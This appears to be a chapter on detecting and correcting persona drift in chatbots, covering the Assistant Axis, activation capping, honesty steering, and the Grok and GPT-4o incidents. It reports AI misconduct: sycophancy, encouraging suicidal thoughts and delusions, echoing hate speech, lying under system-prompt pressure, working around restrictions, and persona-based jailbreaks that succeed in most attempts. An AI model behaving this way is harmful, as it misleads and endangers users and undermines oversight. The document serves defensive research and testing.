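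### How to find the Assistant Axis

A developer may not know in advance which trait will change. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default character, whatever character it moves towards. We have already seen that the default Assistant lies at one end of the main dimension along which their 275 roles differ. To turn this observation into a monitor, they used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and followed these steps:

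1. Write five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. This gives 1,200 replies per role.
2. Have an LLM judge sort the replies into those that fully play the role, those that partly play it while still identifying as an AI, and those that don't play it.
3. Average the activations for each role's successful replies to get a role vector.
4. Put the same questions to the model in its default character and average those activations as well.
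5. Subtract:

Assistant Axis = mean(default replies) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

This is a difference of means like the one for warmth, but one of the means is taken over hundreds of characters. At the middle layer of each model, the difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main dimension of the role vectors. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference for other models, because the main dimension may not always correspond to the Assistant.

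Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When Qwen was steered away from the Assistant end and told to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it said it was a language model developed in China. Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose when steered further.

### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations for each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested models had no system prompt. Their readings stayed in the normal Assistant range for coding and writing but fell much lower for the other two subjects, whichever model played the user.

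The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the reading changed from the previous reply. A model's position on the axis therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. Some of the apparent drift may be a reaction to increasingly personal messages. Sending the same messages in fresh conversations, as in the earlier test for drift, would help separate this reaction from actual drift.

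The effect can also reverse. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's reading fell, and it consistently gave unethical information. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought the reading back up, and Qwen then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

### The link with harmful replies

A low reading doesn't always mean something is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this in Qwen with 2,750 opening exchanges, in which the model played different roles while answering an innocent question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and counted the harmful replies. The correlation between the first reading and the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the reading explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

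Much of the remaining variation in harmful replies depends on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Harmful replies were very rare near the Assistant end, so the axis is better at showing that a model is probably safe than that it is dangerous.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, offer a possible reason. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma 3 4B into separate features, and found that role-play personas keep many of the features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories the model writes don't. Playing a role therefore seems to add to the Assistant rather than replace it completely.

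They also found features that are active when a model is immersed in a role or story. These features sometimes became active in the default Assistant when users expressed strong emotions, and the replies became oddly theatrical. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. A monitor that checks only for gradual decline could miss a sudden shift like Gemma's.

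### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to correct drift as well as detect it. Constantly steering a model towards the Assistant would make persona-based jailbreaks less effective, but it could also reduce the model's abilities. *Activation capping* changes the activations only when their reading falls below a threshold τ. With the axis v scaled to a length of 1, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

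Although the rule is called a cap, here it sets a lower limit on the reading. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 2. Activations of (3, 1) have a reading of 2.6, so the minimum in the rule is 0 and nothing changes. Activations of (1, 1) have a reading of 1.4, which is 0.6 too low. The rule adds 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.36, 1.48), which has a reading of 2.

To set the threshold, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 readings from the default Assistant and the roles. Setting it at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They had to apply the rule simultaneously at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

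The test of capping used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, while the same kind of question without a jailbreak drew harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives a lower figure of roughly 50%.

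A 60% reduction still leaves many successful attacks. If 80% succeed without the cap, about 32% succeed with it. The result may also be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same attacks and benchmarks they used to measure it. They did test the chosen setting on separate conversations. When they replayed the one in which Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, capped Qwen no longer encouraged a user's delusion that they had awakened an AI.

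The threshold is close to the average reading for default Assistant replies, so the cap probably makes small adjustments to many ordinary replies as well as large ones to replies that have drifted. The benchmarks suggest that these adjustments do little harm to the abilities tested, but don't show whether the Assistant's manner becomes more uniform.

### When the threshold or the axis doesn't fit

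Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) independently reproduced the axis in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracting it from Qwen3-32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own English runs. A developer can therefore build the axis with far fewer roles and questions than Lu and colleagues used.

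The threshold transferred less well. Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction in 30 other languages, and the similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30, the model's default replies fell below the English threshold on average. A cap set at the English threshold would therefore change them even if nothing had gone wrong, especially in languages with little training text. Yoo and colleagues measured only the readings, so the cap's effect on reply quality is unknown.

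The difference in direction mattered less for steering. The test used harmful requests in nine languages, combined with a jailbreak that assigns the model a harmful character. Steering towards the Assistant reduced clearly harmful replies from 51% to 23%, and at that strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. A school whose pupils write in several languages could probably start with one axis, but it should set a separate threshold for each language.

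The axis may also point away from the persona a developer wants. In Qwen, "goofy" and "flippant" were among the traits least similar to the default Assistant, and "comedian" and "pirate" were among the least similar roles. A cap could therefore make a playful tutor more solemn, or correct a game studio's pirate character as if it were drift. In Llama, by contrast, "patient" was one of the traits most similar to the default. These results only measure similarity between directions, and nobody has tested the cap on a playful tutor. The developer should therefore compare the tutor's playfulness with and without the cap before using it.

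For the same reason, the tutor could become less playful without moving away from the Assistant. A developer who cares about playfulness needs to measure it separately. Lu and colleagues also warn that some parts of a persona may not correspond to a single direction, or may not be visible in the activations at all. They did not test frontier models or any model in a reasoning mode.

A monitor can miss drift during a coding session. Ding and colleagues found that 17 of 23 models became noticeably less Assistant-like after a long one. On a scale from 0 to 3, each of the 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower than in a control where meaningless text of the same length replaced the session. They asked the models about themselves after the coding, while Lu and colleagues, who saw little drift, took readings from the coding replies. A model could seem stable during the task and still answer a personal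 question differently afterwards, so developers should also test what happens when the subject changes.

### Correcting only the tokens that need it

Capping raises a low reading to the threshold and stops there. Herbster and colleagues developed two methods that can push further. They first had a model answer the same questions honestly and dishonestly, and used logistic regression to find the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. The regression also gives a boundary m, below which a token's activations look more like dishonest replies. For a token with a reading p below m, the new reading is

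steering to a target: p ← s

steering to a mirror image: p ← p + 2α(m − p)

s is a target based on the readings of honest replies, and α is the steering strength. At α = 1, the second rule moves a token as far above the boundary as it was below. Both rules leave tokens above the boundary unchanged. The table compares both rules with a constant vector and a cap for three invented tokens. The boundary and cap are at 2, and the target is at 5.

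| Original reading | Constant, +3 | Cap | Target | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 4.8 | 2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The constant vector pushes the first token well beyond the target, although that token needed no correction. The second token is only slightly below the boundary, but the target method moves it a long way, while the mirror method barely changes it.

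Herbster and colleagues tested all three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B under system prompts that told the models to hide their mistakes or dismiss users' feelings. In one scenario, the user asked about a code review in which the model had missed a security flaw. In Llama, the methods recovered similar amounts of the intended behaviour, raising honesty to about 62–77 out of 100 and compassion to about 71–78, with coherence of at least 87.

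The methods differed more in their side effects. The mirror method preserved general abilities best and the constant vector worst. The target method did well except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, ordinary benchmark questions that had nothing to do with lying produced readings near or below the boundary, and the method moved many of those readings all the way to the target. The boundary came from conversations about mistakes and didn't suit other topics. A threshold based on maths lessons could fail in the same way when a pupil starts writing a poem.

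### Several turns and other kinds of dishonesty

Herbster and colleagues tested the corrections in short conversations, with an unsteered copy of the model playing a user who asked about a concealed failure for 5 turns or sought emotional support for 10. All three methods maintained honesty or compassion throughout, but coherence declined with the constant vector in the emotional conversations. The mirror method caused the least repetition. These tests are too short to show how the methods would perform in longer conversations, such as a 40-message homework session.

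Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in four situations that it wasn't built for. The results below are for Llama.

| Situation | Measure | Without this steering | Target | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to lie (MASK benchmark) | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us*, with two deceptive players | Games won by the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
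| Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned | Honesty score on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In the fourth situation, an investigator tried to find behaviours that fine-tuned models had learned to hide. It succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time with either new method, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

This is unusually good evidence that a steering vector can work outside its original task. Zeng and colleagues left open whether trait directions survive fine-tuning, and this result partly answers that question, because a direction from the original model still worked after fine-tuning had changed the weights. However, the steered model scored 79.4% on honesty, well above the model's 56.3% before the harmful fine-tuning, so the vector may have added honesty instead of repairing the damage from fine-tuning.

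The *Among Us* result also shows why a correction shouldn't always be on. Deception is part of that game, and a player who can't bluff will lose. Similarly, an honesty vector that keeps a tutor from giving pupils false answers might spoil a history lesson in which the tutor plays a spy. Honesty may also transfer more easily than other traits, and there is no comparable evidence for playfulness.

### Setting a threshold for the tutor

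The school's developer could start with a few hundred real replies, covering different subjects, tasks and languages, that teachers have judged to be in character. Suppose their playfulness readings average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 2% of these good replies would fall below a threshold of 4, and about 16% would fall below a threshold of 5. The developer then needs replies that have lost the persona, to see how many fall below each threshold. If most of them score 5.5, neither threshold is useful.

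Readings averaged over a whole reply are suitable for raising an alarm, but the correction methods act on single tokens, whose readings vary more. The developer therefore has to set the correction thresholds using token readings, then check complete replies for playfulness, coherence and correctness. Changing the model, the system prompt or the tasks can shift the readings even when the tutor still behaves well, so each change requires a new check.

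### Correcting drift without activations

All these methods require access to the model's activations, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. A school that rents its model through one can still pay for a judge to score the text and trigger a reminder when the score moves too far, as Leins and colleagues did.

Ding and colleagues tested a correction that takes less computation and doesn't need a judge. They inserted one short scripted exchange into a long session, containing a reminder of the model's identity and an example of the intended kind of answer. This restored the original Assistant manner in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect didn't noticeably fade over the periods they tested. However, control exchanges suggested that any interruption that reset the tone of the conversation would provide part of the benefit. A developer who tries this should compare the reminder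 with a neutral exchange of the same length, and check that it restores the tutor's own persona instead of the standard Assistant's.

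## Deciding before release what to rely on

Monitoring can limit the damage from a failing persona, but the developer first has to decide whether to release it. In 2025, two widely used chatbots changed character after updates, and both companies published accounts of what went wrong.

### Grok's extra instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code around the model late the previous evening had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct.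 Another told it to reflect the tone of the post, which in a thread full of hate speech meant adding more. The third told it to "keep it engaging".

The quoted explanation may be incomplete because the outdated lines are the only cause it gives. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI had openly changed Grok's instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

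Two tests might have caught the problem. The easier one compares the full text that reaches the model with the prompt the developer approved. It would also have revealed the missing prompt in the case of the agent Paul. The other has the chatbot reply to saved threads, including extremist ones, after every change to the surrounding code. xAI reproduced the behaviour well enough to find the responsible lines, so running the same experiment a day earlier would probably have exposed the problem. A test using polite questions in fresh conversations could easily have missed it, because the instruction about tone caused harm in threads that were already hostile.

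### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

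The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was weak evidence about sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the replies. People often like flattery, so sycophancy may even have improved the result.

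A better test would show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. The developer would have to run it on the finished model as well as on each change. If three changes each raise sycophancy by 3 points and the limit is 5, each passes alone, but together they may raise it by 9.

OpenAI changed the system prompt two days after completing the release, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a failure that reached 1% of them would have affected 5 million.

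### What developers disclose about their tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It didn't say how bad a result would have to be to block one.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, the developer's instructions limit the model to one haiku per reply and the user asks for three, so a reply passes only if it contains one haiku. A grading model scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is at least 6.

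Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. With 596 prompts, the last two figures each have a margin of error of 2.5 to 3 points, so they are too close to rank. The test also has fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to measure how reliably a model follows any one clause. Guo and Wolfe describe the test as low-resolution and say it uses simple, everyday requests. They plan to add longer conversations and adversarial prompts.

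Anthropic's published tests include more difficult situations. In the tests reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. The investigator could write the system prompt, play the user, simulate tools and restart a conversation to try another approach. A judge scored the sessions on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including character traits. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the choice of scenarios.

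Such comparisons can reveal that a trait got worse in a new version. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts that told it to make false claims it considered fairly harmless. An improvement can also come with a new problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, slightly more often.

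Developers' practice after smaller updates is harder to assess. In August 2026, OpenAI published safety evaluations for an update to a ChatGPT model, including new tests for users under 18. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. In its June safety framework, xAI (2026) lists events that may trigger a new evaluation, such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. The list doesn't mention prompt changes, but it does include any reason to believe the previous risk assessment no longer holds.

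Some developers disclose much less. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and that the company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. Chan writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published full specifications of intended behaviour, and that readers of those specifications often couldn't tell which behaviours had a matching test. Chan recommends that developers report a result for every specified behaviour or explain why there isn't one.

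Outside audits can fill part of this gap. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed et al. (2026) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about intended behaviour. Using each developer's own model as the judge, they found inconsistencies of up to 20%. But an outside audit can't cover a persona that a school has written for its own pupils, so the school has to test that persona itself.

### A test grid for a warm but frank assistant

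Suppose the school wants a warm but frank assistant that comments on older pupils' essays, maths solutions and personal plans, such as revising through the night before an exam. The developer defines a frank reply as one that clearly states the most serious problem in what the pupil has shared. A pupil may ask for gentler wording, but the assistant must still mention the problem.

The grid combines the three tasks with whether the pupil asks only for praise and whether the message is the 1st or the 30th in the conversation, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. Each cell has ten messages about different pieces of work, and their wording ranges from careful sentences to a misspelt line. The developer sends every message once with the persona prompt and once without it, using the same saved conversation both times.

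A judge then scores the replies for frankness from 0 to 100. The developer has checked this judge's scores against teachers' ratings. Before seeing any results, the developer requires a mean of at least 70 overall and at least 60 in every cell. The table shows the average score with the persona prompt and how many of the ten replies were less frank than without it. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Asks for praise only | 1st message: frankness | less frank | 30th message: frankness | less frank |
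|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | No | 86 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Essay | Yes | 76 | 1 | 68 | 1 |
| Maths | No | 92 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Maths | Yes | 86 | 0 | 80 | 1 |
| Plan | No | 82 | 0 | 72 | 1 |
| Plan | Yes | 64 | 2 | 34 | 7 |

The twelve averages add up to 912, so the mean is 912/12 = 76. For its confidence interval, suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 22 in the last cell and 12 in each of the others. Then

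standard error = √((11 × 12² + 22²) / 10) / 12 ≈ 1.2

The 95% interval extends about 2.4 points either way, from roughly 74 to 78. The mean passes comfortably. The prompt made 13 of the 120 replies (11%) less frank, which might also seem tolerable.

The last cell, where a pupil asks for support with a personal plan late in a conversation, fails badly. Average frankness is 34, and the persona prompt moves seven replies out of ten the wrong way. The ten scores are 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60 and 80. Their standard deviation is 22, so the standard error is 22/√10, or about 7. With ten scores, the 95% interval for the average is 2.26 standard errors either way, or 18 to 50, which is entirely below the required 60.

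The lowest of twelve averages is probably somewhat too low by chance, so the developer tests this cell again with 20 new messages. They average 38, with an interval from 28 to 48, which confirms the failure.

Changing one condition at a time would have missed how far frankness falls when all three change together. Starting from the first message about an essay, switching to a plan lowers frankness by 4 points, asking for praise lowers it by 10, and moving to the 30th message lowers it by 4. If these losses added up, the score with all three changes would be 68. It is 34 because the conditions reinforce each other. A developer who can't test every combination should at least test the one that seems most likely to fail.

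The developer should score warmth separately and set a minimum for it. If the replies in the last cell score 94 for warmth, averaging the two traits gives 64, which would pass. The test should also include some good essays and sensible plans. Otherwise, an assistant that finds a serious problem in everything would score very well for frankness, and pupils would get the "wet blanket" replies that Anthropic measured.

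### Lapses in tone and lapses in safety

A failed cell matters more when the replies could do the pupil more harm. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, which lets context alone change a model's tone but requires an explicit instruction to change its default truthfulness.

The same trait can cause a lapse in tone or a lapse in safety. An assistant that is too gentle about a dull opening paragraph has the wrong tone, but one that encourages a pupil who plans to stop taking prescribed medicine before an exam is unsafe. The developer can accept a few lapses in tone and improve the prompt later. A lapse in safety should block the release, even if the average score is high and messages like the pupil's are rare.

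Edits to tone still need safety tests. Two of the three lines that xAI blamed were about matching other people's tone and being engaging. At OpenAI, sycophancy turned out to be the danger, but some expert testers had been more concerned about the new model's tone and style.

A change of tone can also upset people who are attached to a chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study of 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. The share for Replika rose from 13% to 38% after the app removed erotic role-play. People who post on Reddit may be unusually heavy users, and some of the complaints may have concerned other changes. Still, a developer who makes a popular assistant less warm should warn its users,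 even when the change makes it safer.

For dangerous replies, the developer should count failures instead of averaging scores. If none of n replies fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 replies. The formula gives a slightly high limit for very small samples, but the exact limit for ten replies is still 26%. A safety cell therefore needs far more than the ten messages that exposed the problem with personal plans.

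### Choosing between a prompt, a vector and training

The developer tries three remedies. The first is a rewritten prompt, repeated every few messages, that requires the assistant to name the most serious problem first. The second adds a steering vector extracted from replies that correct a pupil kindly. The third trains the persona into the model and keeps the rewritten prompt. The final test uses new messages because the developer used the old ones to design the remedies. These results are invented too.

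| Version | Mean frankness | Worst cell | Less frank than with no persona | Maths answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 76 | 34 | 11% | 94% |
| Rewritten, repeated prompt | 81 | 52 | 6% | 94% |
| Rewritten prompt and vector | 83 | 66 | 4% | 87% |
| Trained persona and rewritten prompt | 85 | 73 | 3% | 93% |

A prompt is enough when every cell passes and an occasional lapse would do little harm. The rewritten prompt is clearly better than the first, but its worst cell still fails. Even the first prompt would have passed for an assistant that handled only essays and maths, since its lowest score on those tasks was 68.

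A vector is worth adding when the prompt works in easy conversations but weakens in long ones or under pressure from users, and when the developer can access the model's activations. Adding one makes little sense for a trait the model already shows strongly. Here, the vector raises the worst cell above 60 but lowers maths accuracy by 7 percentage points. The developer could reduce the vector's strength or switch it off for maths, but would then have to test that version.

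Training makes sense when a lapse could cause harm, better prompts still fail, and the school expects to use the model long enough to justify the cost. It also offers some protection if a software error removes the prompt. The school can keep the prompt as well. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the trained model handled harmful requests in both short and long conversations.

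The trained version is the only one in the table that passes on frankness and stays within a point of the original accuracy, but it takes the longest to prepare. The school could therefore release the prompted assistant for essays and maths, pass conversations about personal plans to a teacher, and let the assistant handle those conversations once the trained version has passed its safety tests. The software that recognises such conversations would need testing too, because a pupil might mention a dangerous plan in the middle of an essay.

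### What to watch and what to test again

Even a large test can miss rare failures. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of replies. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a developer would need to check about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural tests, so some failures will appear only after release.

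The school's developer can send a small set of fixed messages to the live assistant every hour and compare the replies with earlier ones. If the set had included a hostile thread, such a check could have raised an alarm about Grok well before the 16 hours were up. A judge can score a sample of real conversations, with extra weight on the weakest cells, and teachers need a simple way to report a bad reply. Activation capping can correct some drift automatically, but it doesn't replace these checks. The developer should keep the previous version ready to restore, and practise restoring it.

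Each kind of change calls for different tests:

| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Code that assembles the prompt | The full text the model receives, on first, later and resumed turns, then the weakest cells |
| Wording of the prompt | The whole grid, including safety cells when the edit concerns only tone |
| Vector or steering strength | The whole grid, input by input, plus coherence, accuracy and refusals |
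| Training data or rewards | The finished model with all changes combined, compared with the previous release |
| Model | Everything, starting without a persona, with new vectors and monitoring thresholds |
| Memory or tools | Conversations with returning users, and questions about identity and opinions with the tools switched on |

Memory is on the list because OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

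A new prompt needs to be tested on the whole grid because its effects can be uneven. The Decoder reported that, in tests by the New York Times, changes xAI had made by 11 July 2025 moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. Its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left, so a developer who checked only one of these subjects would have misjudged the change.

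A new model can fail on questions that the old one handled well. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI on two problems with Grok 4, which xAI had released that month. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and could find the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked what it thought about something, it searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk and tried to match them. xAI fixed both problems by editing the prompt. A developer can ask these two questions in a minute, but web search must be switched on.
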